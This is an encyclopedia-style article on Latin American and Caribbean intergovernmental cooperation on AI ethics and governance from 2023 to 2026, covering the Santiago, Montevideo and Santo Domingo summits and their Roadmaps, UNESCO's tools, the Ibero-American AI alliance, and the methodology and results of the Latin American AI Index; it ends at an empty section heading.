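# Latin American regional cooperation on AI ethics and governance

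## The first ministerial summit and the Santiago Declaration, to October 2023

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean use meetings, declarations and work plans to try to agree on common principles for the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and to take on some work together. Ministers and senior officials have met for this purpose in Santiago de Chile in October 2023, Montevideo in October 2024 and Santo Domingo in June 2026, according to the *Declaración de Santiago* entry in the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, provides the ethical standard the governments draw on. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, helps countries design national AI policies on request. UNESCO and CAF also gave the first summit technical and financial support.

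### UNESCO's standard, its tools and CAF

The standard is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the agency's 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out four broad values (human rights, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies), ten principles such as privacy, transparency and human oversight, and eleven areas of policy, from data to health. Much of it is general, but a few provisions are specific. Under these, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, a human should have the final say in decisions of life and death, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. The Recommendation does not by itself bind governments. The member states recommended that each state apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures its constitution allows.

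They also expected countries to start from very different places, and gave UNESCO the job of building two tools to help. One, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), or RAM, is a questionnaire for assessing a whole country. Its five parts cover law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil-society groups. If the country has an AI strategy, the team must also find out whether it has a budget, whether it provides for monitoring and whether anyone has checked that it works. The assessment ends with a country report, which includes a plan for building up what is missing. UNESCO stresses that the RAM is not meant to rank countries. UNESCO published its 57-page readiness report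 on Chile, *Chile* (2023), in the year the country hosted the first summit.

UNESCO designed its *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) for individual AI systems, and mainly for the officials who buy them. It gives these officials questions to ask so that a purchase meets the standards of the Recommendation. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* explains that an institution can use it both before a system goes live and while it is running. A readiness report might show a government that its procurement rules do not cover AI, while the impact assessment would help a ministry judge a particular product. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, ten months before the Santiago meeting.

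CAF had joined by then. In May 2022 its president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, signed a letter of intent with Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics. CAF (2022) announced that the two institutions had pledged to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments, which would help put the Recommendation into practice through methods, guidelines and training. UNESCO and CAF therefore announced the plan about seventeen months before the summit that made it well known, where the region's ministers took it up together.

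### Why governments wanted a regional voice

The ministers at the first summit set out their reasons in the *Declaración de Santiago* (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, 2023). They wrote that developing countries, their priorities and their capacities had been absent or poorly represented in the global coordination and governance of technology. This complaint was standard UN language by 2023. A footnote in the declaration credits it to the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation, and in 2021 UNESCO's members had called low- and middle-income countries "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

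Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, who led the negotiations, said that the United Nations would present a proposal on AI governance by December and that it would be historic for Latin America to arrive there as a bloc, in remarks carried by Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). She said the region had not managed this with the internet or in the early days of machine learning. In a press release published by Mediabanco (2023), her ministry warned that without joint representation, developers in the Global North might go on building AI that takes no account of the region's cultures, languages and data. Díaz-Granados also backed the bloc, but noted that its members would differ in digital maturity.

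The ministers' other grievance was the division of labour in making AI. They wanted people from the region to help research and build the technology, instead of serving as "mere producers of raw data or manual annotations with low added value". Annotation means labelling images or text by hand so that a model can learn from the labels. The ministers took the phrase from the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact in Latin America, written by a group of researchers and dated 10 March 2023, and cited it in a footnote.

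That declaration came out of Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting held at the Universidad de la República in Montevideo from 6 to 10 March 2023. The organisers had sent participants a survey asking why the region's cultural diversity matters for AI, and most answers stressed that Latin Americans generate data for AI but have too small a part in developing it. The survey prompted the declaration, which over 200 participants wrote and signed, according to KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025). A few days after the meeting, Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital-rights group, had counted more than 100 signatories, so the list apparently kept growing. Most of the signatories it named, including Luciana Benotti of Córdoba and Sandra Avila of Campinas, work at Latin American universities, but the well-known US-based computer scientists Peter Norvig, Stuart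 Russell and Moshe Vardi also signed.

Two signatories explained the complaint to the journalist Massare (2023) in *Automatización y dependencia*. Fernando Schapachnik of the University of Buenos Aires said that the region did not want to be a mere consumer of AI or a source of cheap labour for it. Benotti said that Latin America hands over raw data and gets AI back, much as it exports grain and imports processed meals. The researchers presented their declaration on 10 March, twelve days before the publication of an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Massare is therefore wrong to present the declaration as an answer to that letter.

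The ministers kept some of the researchers' wording but not their harder demands. The researchers' Spanish wording appears in *Proyecto de Resolución* (Vargas Matyi, 2023), a motion by an Argentine member of congress asking the Chamber of Deputies to endorse their declaration. The ministers' sentence on raw data is nearly identical to the researchers'. The ministers dropped the word "fully" from the call to integrate the region's cultures into AI, changed "Latin Americans" to "people of the region", and added a reference to national and regional priorities and capacities. They also borrowed a line on respecting cultural and other differences. They left out the proposals to classify technologies by risk and suspend those with unacceptable risks, and the demand that productivity gains go directly into better working conditions. They also replaced the call for "sovereignty" over AI strategy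 and regulation with one for "autonomy and independence" in decision-making.

Two Montevideo Declarations on AI are easy to confuse. Ministers and senior officials adopted the Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit's *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) at their second summit, on 3 and 4 October 2024. The Santiago text predates it, so the Montevideo Declaration mentioned there can only be the researchers' one.

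### What the governments signed

Eighteen delegations were present when the meeting opened on 23 October 2023, and they negotiated that afternoon. The signing took place in La Moneda, Chile's presidential palace. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists twenty signatories: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. Cuba and Ecuador were not on the first day's list of delegations. The national policies of Chile, Uruguay, Mexico, Argentina and Colombia have since diverged.

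The Santiago Declaration opens with a fourteen-paragraph preamble, in which the ministers reaffirmed international human-rights law and the rule that people have the same rights online as offline. They wrote that AI could make the region's economies more productive and inclusive, but that some uses threaten jobs, privacy and democracy. They welcomed the UNESCO Recommendation as an important reference and included most of its principles in a long list of their own, but left out its warning against social scoring and mass surveillance. They called states best placed to set rules for technology within an ethical framework, and stressed the demand for new policies and legal norms. They also gave companies a duty to look for and repair the harm their systems do, though only in line with each country's own laws.

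Eleven proclamations follow, and their verbs matter more than their subjects.

| No. | Subject | How the ministers put it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National, regional and international AI policies | Countries "will take into account" the UNESCO Recommendation and its two tools, and "will promote" wide participation |
| 2 | New laws | Signatories "agree to begin an analysis" of the need for them |
| 3 | Public understanding, skills and teacher training | "Fundamental" |
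| 4 | Inclusion and gender equality | Countries are to promote policies for them |
| 5 | Effects on workers | Monitoring them is "a priority" |
| 6 | More investment | "Fundamental" |
| 7 | Evidence on the social impact of AI | Countries "should" produce more of it |
| 8 | Coordinated positions on the future of AI | Countries should be able to benefit from them |
| 9 | Conditions for innovation and home-grown solutions | "Indispensable" |
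| 10 | Quality and safe exchange of data | "Positive" |
| 11 | Shared infrastructure and computing power | "Advisable" |

The signatories promised only to start studying whether they needed new legal frameworks for AI, a much weaker position than the preamble's. The study was supposed to seek a balance between controlling risks through rules that apply in advance and encouraging innovation in the region. In the Spanish text, the sentence about this balance stops after its first half and innovation appears in a separate fragment, which suggests a late compromise or hurried editing. A government could complete the study, conclude that it needed no AI law and still have kept its promise, which may partly explain why twenty governments with very different politics were able to sign.

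The regional bloc, which Etcheverry and Díaz-Granados had presented as the main prize, appears only in the eighth proclamation. The ministers said that coordinated positions could benefit their countries, but they neither agreed to adopt any nor set up a procedure for reaching them. Sharing computing power is among the more obvious gains from cooperation, since training large models takes more of it than most of these countries can afford alone, but nobody offered machines, a site or money.

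The firm commitments are in the decisions at the end, and they concern procedure:

- The governments approved a Working Group "with a view to" an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean, within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation.
- They elected Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024.
- Each country undertook to name a focal point, that is, an official through whom the others could reach it.

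They also decided to deepen their dialogue and to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to continue supporting the group for two years. In the remaining decisions, they thanked Chile, UNESCO and CAF.

### The planned council and the force of the declaration

Under the plan, national officials would first work together in the group led by Chile, probably with help from UNESCO and CAF, to prepare a permanent council of governments. The ministers gave the council one purpose, to strengthen the region's capacities in AI. They left open who would sit on it, how it would vote, who would pay for it and when it would start. They also did not say whether it could adopt common positions on behalf of its members. Without that power, it could hardly have given the region the single voice that Etcheverry wanted. Chile's science ministry was more confident than the text allows, and in a press release on the opening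 day, before the negotiations had ended, it spoke of the council that "will be created" as a result of the meeting. The Working Group, at least, was set up, as the roadmap of the second Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit (2024) records.

Legally, the Santiago Declaration seems to be only a political commitment. Under international law a text binds states if they intended it to, whatever its title, and lawyers look for signs of that intention such as clauses on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. The declaration has no such clauses, and it has no budget, no reporting duty and no consequence for a government that ignores it. The human-rights treaties that the ministers reaffirmed already bound the states that had joined them. The signatories also promised to take into account the UNESCO Recommendation, which was already a voluntary standard. The Chilean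 press release had cited UNESCO's view that governments urgently needed to go "beyond voluntary commitments".

Ministers can still cite the Santiago Declaration at home when asking for staff or a readiness assessment, and a named focal point gives other governments someone to call. But any pressure the declaration puts on a reluctant government is political, and a change of president can remove that pressure.

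ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024) is a different document from the October 2023 declaration of the same name. It comes from a conference for which ECLAC, the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, serves as technical secretariat. Government representatives used it to adopt eLAC2026, the current version of the region's general digital agenda, on 8 November 2024. AI is one of many subjects in it, alongside rural internet access, digital security and online public services, and the text does not mention the Working Group or the planned council. ECLAC also has its own Montevideo declaration, *Montevideo declaration. Building together in the digital age* (2022), which dates from 18 November 2022, four months before the researchers met at Khipu.

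## From Montevideo to Santo Domingo: the later summits, 2024 to 2026

Colombia hosted a ministerial meeting on AI in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, two months before the Working Group's second summit, in Montevideo. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), ministers and officials from seventeen countries described their meeting as part of the process begun in Santiago and expected the Montevideo summit to consolidate the results. They mostly promised to exchange good practice, for example on AI centres, training programmes and the use of AI in public services.

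In Cartagena the governments went further on regional coordination than in Santiago, where they had only noted that coordinated positions could benefit them. They undertook to promote a dialogue aimed at agreeing on such positions in international forums, with a view to the Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations was due to adopt that September. They left the dialogue to existing forums and set up no procedure for reaching a position. They also wanted to share methods for building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese, using data that take account of the region's cultures. Cuba entered a reservation on the paragraph thanking outside organisations, because some of them do not represent every country in the region. Those thanked include the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank, and Cuba takes part in neither.

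### Montevideo, October 2024

Twenty countries attended the second Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit on 3 and 4 October 2024 and unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the third, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024). The ministers thanked Chile for leading the Working Group and handed the task to Uruguay. They agreed to hold the summit every year to discuss regional policy and follow up on the Roadmap, a common plan of work. They also accepted an offer from UNESCO and CAF to continue as the Working Group's technical secretariat, and expressed interest in carrying out UNESCO's readiness assessment in every country to produce a diagnosis of the region.

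In the preamble, the ministers stressed that every government may shape its own AI policy to suit its interests and situation, provided it does not ignore regional and global governance. That qualification is weak. A government can claim to be following the Montevideo Declaration whether it passes a strict risk-based law or no AI law at all. The Santiago ministers had already limited companies' duties to what national law requires, and in Montevideo the governments extended this deference to national decisions to AI policy as a whole.

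The Montevideo text does not mention the intergovernmental council that the Working Group was supposed to prepare, and the ministers did not explain the omission. A year after creating the Working Group, they described it as a "space for permanent dialogue" and asked it to write its own terms of reference. Creating a council would have required them to settle the questions left open in Santiago, and governments that had just insisted on their freedom to set policy may have preferred to avoid those questions.

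The ministers were bolder about sovereignty than they had been in Santiago, where they avoided the word. They called the Roadmap an instrument to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", but did not define the term.

### The first Roadmap

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) was ready on 2 October, the day before the summit opened. The national focal points had chosen eleven products in five areas, considering what was feasible and what technical help they could get.

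| Area | Products for 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A map of AI rules in the region; a method for designing regulation and supervising compliance; a mechanism for coordination on disinformation |
| Skills and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchanges and a guide on gender; a study of racism and discrimination in public security |
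| Environment and climate | A guide to using AI for disaster resilience and environmental protection; a study of AI's own environmental risks |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on data governance for training algorithms |

Most of these products are studies, guides or training, and a government could help complete all eleven without changing any of its laws. The product closest to regulation is the method for designing it, which UNESCO and CAF offered to help countries apply on request. Under the same heading, the officials planned annual reports on how far countries had used the readiness assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment. Such reports would have made it easier to compare what countries promised with what they did.

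The officials relied on a 2020 estimate that automation threatened more than a quarter of jobs in the region, against an OECD average of 14%. That estimate predates today's generative AI, so it is a poor guide to which jobs are exposed now. On infrastructure, they wanted the study to look at ways to share and finance computing centres. This was a modest but useful step beyond Santiago, where ministers had only called shared computing power "advisable".

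The officials planned to finish within 12 months, except for the recommendations on data governance, which had to deal with privacy and copyright and would need longer. Subgroups of interested countries would work on the different areas, each with a timetable and intermediate milestones. The Working Group would check progress twice a year, and the ministers would review and update the Roadmap at their annual summits. UNESCO and CAF would provide technical and financial help. The officials did not set budgets for individual products or consequences for missing a deadline.

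### A late summit and an uncertain record

The ministers held the next annual summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, more than twenty months after Montevideo. In September 2025 the organisers were still planning to hold it on 2 and 3 October, as Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) reported. The reason for the delay of almost nine months is unclear.

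The delay mattered because the summit was also where ministers were to review the work. The 12-month period ended around October 2025, and for most of the following year ministers had no summit at which to assess the results. The Working Group could still carry out its twice-yearly checks, but the officials who conduct them are also responsible for the work.

It is hard to establish how many of the eleven products the governments and their partners finished. At Santo Domingo, the ministers praised the first Roadmap for enabling progress on regional instruments for AI governance, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The OECD's summary does not link that praise to any finished study, guide or method.

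The second Roadmap offers some indirect evidence. Four of the original products have close relatives in it:

- The disinformation mechanism has become a group of specialists with a response playbook.
- The work on gender continues as an open online course.
- Further studies and workshops on technological infrastructure follow the planned study of computing demand.
- The recommendations on data governance have a counterpart in a regional standard for data infrastructure and in work on data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out uses of data.

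In each case, the evidence does not show whether the governments completed a first stage and moved on to the next or carried unfinished work forward under a new name. There is even less evidence about the other seven products, including the map of regulations and the study of racism in public security. General praise from the governments responsible for the work is weak evidence that they delivered it.

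### Santo Domingo, June 2026

More than 20 countries approved the Santo Domingo Declaration, according to the science news service SciDev.Net (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026). They also adopted a Roadmap for 2026–2027, which keeps the first roadmap's five areas and again allows 12 months for the work. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) presented the result as a further step towards putting public policies into practice. The OECD likewise describes a transition from planning to implementation. That is only partly true, because several of the outputs it lists are again studies, workshops and courses.

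The work on disinformation is the most operational part. Under the first Roadmap, a subgroup of national institutions was to exchange good practice, especially on elections. The new Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence will also draw on academics and staff of international organisations. According to SciDev.Net, its members will monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. The playbook is meant to help governments respond quickly to incidents. Luciana Benotti, one of the researchers behind the 2023 Montevideo Declaration, told SciDev.Net that no mathematical method can separate true from false information produced by generative models. If she is right, the group cannot rely on software alone, and much will depend on whether national institutions trust its judgement during an election campaign.

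The standard for data infrastructure could matter more in the long run. In Santiago the ministers had only called the safe exchange of data "positive", and common technical rules would make it easier. But the standard will have this effect only if ministries adopt it in their own systems, and the Roadmap cannot compel them to.

The ministers also made the Working Group a permanent coordination body. It will monitor the new Roadmap, update its outputs periodically and deal with other regional and international networks. The Dominican Republic took over the presidency for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). So far the leadership has gone to each summit's host, first Chile, then Uruguay and now the Dominican Republic. This spreads responsibility around the region, but each new host has to learn the job,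 and UNESCO and CAF provide much of the continuity. The ministers again promised to hold annual summits, although they missed the first deadline after making that promise before.

The OECD's summary of the declaration does not mention the council. Permanent status means the Working Group will continue between summits, and the governments may intend this as a substitute for the council. If so, they have kept a body that coordinates projects and dropped, at least for now, the one that might have spoken for the region. The summary also does not mention voting or adopting common positions.

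A different text, the "Ministerial Declaration of Santo Domingo", has a very similar name. More than 20 countries approved it at the close of another ministerial meeting, as Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026) reported in October.

There are clear lists of the governments that endorsed the Santiago and Cartagena AI declarations, but the Montevideo Declaration names no signatories, and SciDev.Net gives only the total number for Santo Domingo.

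| Country | Santiago, 2023 | Cartagena, 2024 | Montevideo, 2024 | Santo Domingo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Listed | Listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Chile | Listed (host) | Listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Colombia | Listed | Listed (host) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Mexico | Listed | Not listed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Uruguay | Listed | Listed | Host | Unconfirmed |

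Governments miss meetings for many reasons, so Mexico's absence from the Cartagena list does not show that it had left the process. Argentina's presence in Cartagena is likewise weak evidence of its later policy.

### Sovereignty, prohibitions and the measure of success

Federico Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at the Universidad de la República in Montevideo and sits on the steering committee of Khipu, welcomed the work on disinformation and considers regional agreements fundamental. But he pointed out to SciDev.Net that the Santo Domingo agreement leaves out the word "sovereignty", which for him implies using knowledge generated by and for the region. The omission looks like a retreat because the ministers had written of "digital sovereignty" in Montevideo, although they committed to little by doing so. A data standard or a shared computing centre would arguably do more for sovereignty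 in Lecumberry's sense than using the word in an agreement.

The researchers at Khipu had also wanted governments to suspend the most dangerous technologies, but none of the outputs the OECD lists for 2026–2027 takes up that demand. The region's governments have already accepted UNESCO's Recommendation, which includes provisions against social scoring and mass surveillance, but those provisions are voluntary. A regional list of prohibited uses would add political pressure. It would also force governments that want little regulation to say openly whether they accept the list, something the Montevideo clause on national policy lets them avoid.

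Civil-society groups had a channel to the summit. Globethics (2026), an international ethics organisation, published a position paper with contributions from 30 civil-society and academic institutions in ten countries, as well as from regional and international organisations. The organisers consulted them through a survey, a webinar and a meeting in Santo Domingo on 24 June, the day before the ministers' summit began. The contributors wanted people to judge technology by what it contributes to equity. They counted the three summit declarations as part of the region's "solid foundation" (in the paper's English version), so they were trying to build on the ministers' process.

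Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics for Latin America from its Montevideo office, told SciDev.Net that the most important indicator is how many countries turn the commitments into concrete public policies, which is a more demanding test than the number of products. She also warned that governments often adopt AI faster than their institutions can learn to regulate it, and that women, indigenous communities and informal workers are among those most exposed to the results.

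Her test is right for a process that works mainly through guides and advice, but it is hard to apply. A country may pass an AI law because of pressure at home or the example of the European Union, and then cite the regional declarations in the law's preamble. To credit the summits, one would need to find a ministry that used the regional method to draft a rule, or that changed a purchase after an impact assessment. The annual progress reports planned in 2024 could have collected such cases.

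### The Ibero-American alliance and eLAC2028

Two other intergovernmental forums took up AI governance at the end of 2026. On 3 November, twenty countries launched the Ibero-American Artificial Intelligence Alliance in Madrid, with voluntary contributions of up to 500,000 euros a year, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). Argentina and Paraguay did not join. Two days later, heads of state and government adopted the plan at the Ibero-American summit, which brings together Spain, Portugal, Andorra and the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America. Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) reports that Argentina and Paraguay again dissociated themselves from it. Andrés Allamand, the Ibero-American secretary-general, called such reservations "absolutely normal".

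The alliance has three lines of work, which Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) sets out:

- **Data.** The members will create a federated data space, in which each country decides what it shares and on what terms, instead of pooling everything in a single database.
- **Models.** They will develop language models for Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages on a shared technical base. They can draw on existing projects such as Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA and LATAM-GPT, which Chile has promoted.
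- **Computing.** They will match researchers and institutions that need computing power with capacity that already exists. They do not have to build new regional infrastructure.

Membership is voluntary, but a country that joins has to take an active part and contribute public resources, in money or in kind. Participants in the UNESCO summits have never had to do this. The sums are small by the standards of AI development, though, and the leaders' approval does not by itself make a country a member. Ruiz Devesa (2026), in *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano*, judged the Madrid summit positive overall but warned that governments had yet to carry out many of its measures.

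The alliance mostly adds to the ministers' process. The Roadmaps provide for studies of computing and guidance on data, while the alliance is supposed to give countries access to computing and data. It also revives the idea from Cartagena of regional language models. But it cannot replace the summits, because Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname all signed the Santiago Declaration but do not belong to the Ibero-American group.

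eLAC overlaps with the summits far more. On 2 December 2026 governments meeting in São Paulo adopted eLAC2028, the successor to eLAC2026, and put artificial intelligence in the agenda's title. It has 36 objectives, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) counted 24 countries in favour and reported that Brazil had taken over the presidency. Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division for productive development, said that the region need not compete in every part of the AI industry and could become strong in applications for sectors such as farming. He wants countries that host data centres to have some control over the data, and to buy from several suppliers so that they do not depend on one. That is a more practical account of digital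 sovereignty than the ministers gave in Montevideo.

Llinás also wants Latin America to speak "with a single voice" on AI in international forums despite its ideological differences. Chile's science minister had hoped for the same in 2023. Governments now have more meetings at which to agree on a common position, but that does not make agreement more likely, and a government that dislikes the outcome in one forum can turn to another.

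Possible duplication is clearest in computing. At the São Paulo conference, ECLAC presented a report on high-performance computing in Latin America and opportunities for cooperation, according to 24 Horas. The report is close to the study that the ministers had commissioned in Montevideo two years earlier. ECLAC also presented a guide to a regional digital skills framework, while the first Roadmap had called for an AI literacy framework. In Montevideo, the ministers had asked for coordination with eLAC to avoid doing the work twice. If the Working Group uses ECLAC's results, the overlap will save money. Otherwise, the same small teams in national ministries will have to answer two sets of questionnaires and report on two plans.

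## The Latin American AI Index and what its four editions show, 2023 to 2026

ECLAC already gathers comparable data on AI from the region's governments for the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, its Spanish acronym), which has come out every year since 2023. Unlike UNESCO's readiness assessment, ILIA scores countries from 0 to 100 and ranks them. It could therefore help with Gisselle Burbano's test of whether governments turn regional commitments into policy, if its governance score reflects what governments do.

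CENIA, Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, leads the index. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), which contains the 2025 edition's country profiles and methodology, describes CENIA as a research centre that also helps carry out Chile's national AI policy. The European Union paid for the volume through Global Gateway, its programme for investment abroad. Four of the seven coordinators work at CENIA and three at ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. ECLAC's staff collected and analysed the data on national AI strategies, surveyed officials and checked the results with contacts in each country. ECLAC published the volume as a UN document, but without editorial review and with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own, so the ranking is not an official UN assessment.

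### How the researchers calculate a score

The index has four levels. RedCLARA's *Latin America and the Caribbean accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence* reports that the lowest level has more than 100 subindicators, such as the share of people with 5G coverage or the existence of a data protection authority. The researchers average these into indicators, which they combine into sub-dimensions and then into three dimensions.

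The Latin American AI Index first makes the raw figures comparable, usually by dividing them by population. It then fills in missing values, mostly by regression, which estimates a figure from related ones. This is reasonable for 5G coverage, which it estimates from mobile download speeds, but it also estimates English proficiency and the number of science and engineering graduates from a country's total population alone. For research spending in the Dominican Republic, it uses Guatemala's score because the two countries file similarly few patents per person.

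Next they put each measure on a common scale:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The best country on a measure gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Where a lower figure is better, as with the price of broadband, the researchers reverse the scale. A country can lose points without getting worse if the leader pulls ahead. For legal and political questions, they mostly use fixed scores instead, for example 0 for no AI strategy, 50 for one in preparation and 100 for one the government has adopted.

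Finally they apply the weights. Enabling factors (infrastructure, data and skills) count for 40% of the total, research, development and adoption for 35%, and governance for 25%. Chile's governance score for 2025 shows how the levels fit together:

| Sub-dimension and its weight | Chile's indicator scores, with their weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and institutions (50%) | AI strategy 88.89 (50%); involvement of society 100 (25%); institutions 100 (25%) | 94.44 |
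| International links (20%) | Part in setting standards 25 (50%); part in international bodies 100 (50%) | 62.50 |
| Regulation (30%) | AI regulation 50 (10%); personal data 100 (20%); cybersecurity 70.89 (20%); ethics and sustainability 78.42 (50%) | 78.39 |

Soto and colleagues published a score of 83.24 for Chile, the weighted sum of 94.44 (50%), 62.50 (20%) and 78.39 (30%). Chile also scored 65.18 for enabling factors and 67.65 for research, development and adoption, which brought its total to 70.56.

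AI regulation accounts for only 0.75% of the total score, because it makes up a tenth of a sub-dimension that is itself three tenths of governance. A country that went from no AI law to full marks on regulation would gain three quarters of a point.

The index also classes countries as pioneers, adopters or explorers by the maturity of their AI sectors, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025. Executive Summary* (2025). In 2026 all explorers scored below 35. Panama is an adopter with 39.3, according to Rodríguez (2026) in *¿Qué lugar ocupa Panamá en inteligencia artificial?*. The line between adopters and pioneers falls between Colombia's 56.8 and Uruguay's 67.

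### Four editions that do not form a series

The governance dimension has kept the same three parts since the first edition, CENIA's *Latin American Artificial* (2023). That edition also had a chapter on how people in 12 countries saw AI, based on digital media and social networks. The 2024 and 2025 editions scored 19 countries. The 2025 edition, released on 3 October according to ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025), put more emphasis on adoption and skills. The 2026 edition added Trinidad and Tobago, bringing the total to 20, and compared the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. It also introduced a measure of whether people can afford paid generative AI tools and widened the measures of computing power and professional skills, as TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports.

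Soto and colleagues warn that the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Between those editions they added measures of graphics processors, personal data protection and the content of national strategies. They replaced a count of 5G antennas with the share of the population covered. The adoption score had been based 60% on industry and 40% on government. They added generative AI and visits to AI websites, and gave all four equal weight.

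Venezuela shows how much this can matter. Its adoption score fell from 61.44 to 35.17. With the old weights, its 2025 figures for industry and government would have produced about 49, so roughly half the fall seems to come from the new formula. (This is only a rough check, since the researchers may also have moved measures from one indicator to another.)

The 2024 scores also contained spreadsheet errors, which the researchers found while preparing the next edition. They had left conference participation out of the research score, counted research twice by including it in innovation and development, and divided some countries' counts of "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) by the wrong country's population. They published corrected totals, which were lower for every country.

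| Country | 2024, as published | 2024, corrected | 2026 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 73.07 | 70.19 | 71.4 | 1 |
| Brazil | 69.30 | 64.27 | 68.4 | 2 |
| Uruguay | 64.98 | 61.22 | 67.0 | 3 |
| Colombia | 52.64 | 49.52 | 56.8 | 4 |
| Argentina | 55.77 | 52.63 | 55.6 | 6 |
| Mexico | 51.40 | 48.06 | 52.0 | 8 |

Chile's 2026 score is lower than its 2024 score as first published, but slightly higher than the corrected 2024 score. Neither comparison reliably shows whether Chile declined or improved. Salazar Gaitán (2026) reports in *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* that Colombia gained one point between 2025 and 2026, but that isn't reliable evidence of improvement either. Rankings are somewhat more reliable than scores, but a change of formula can alter them too.

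### The results of October 2026

CENIA and ECLAC presented the fourth edition on 20 October 2026, as ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026) reported. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay are well ahead of a middle group, where several countries are within a few points of each other. Costa Rica (56) is between Colombia and Argentina, and Peru (52.7) is just above Mexico, according to Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026). Differences of less than a point mean little because the scores are based on estimates and changing measures.

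Pablo Barceló, a principal researcher at CENIA, said the region is much more mature than four years ago but still has important gaps. All 20 countries now have master's programmes in AI and 14 have doctorates, TeleSemana reports. The researchers also found that 13 of the 20 countries (65%) have at least one specialised AI research centre, up from 11 of 19 (58%) in the previous edition. Trinidad and Tobago may be one of the two additional countries.

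The gap between strategies and budgets matters most for regional cooperation. Of the 20 countries, 17 have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for theirs, and TeleSemana reports that these are far smaller than in richer economies. The other 15 governments also made joint plans at the ministerial summits without setting aside money for them.

A government whose AI strategy has "no budget" may still spend money on AI. In 2025 the researchers gave full marks only to strategies that specified an amount. Chile's and Uruguay's did not, although both governments expected to use public funds and international cooperation. Ministries can pay for AI projects from their ordinary budgets, but that money is easier to cut and harder for outsiders to trace.

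Only 27.6% of large firms, 12.8% of medium-sized firms and 6.8% of small firms use AI. Uruguay leads in all three categories. *Uruguay integra el grupo de países pioneros en IA* (Barrios, 2026) also notes the country's strengths in connectivity and research.

Consumers have adopted AI faster. In the 2025 edition, Soto and colleagues estimated that a third of Chile's mobile subscribers actively used generative AI apps. Across the region, text generation made up 69% of visits to AI websites and process automation only 6%. A country can therefore have many active users and still see little change in how its businesses work.

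### Brazil's graphics processors

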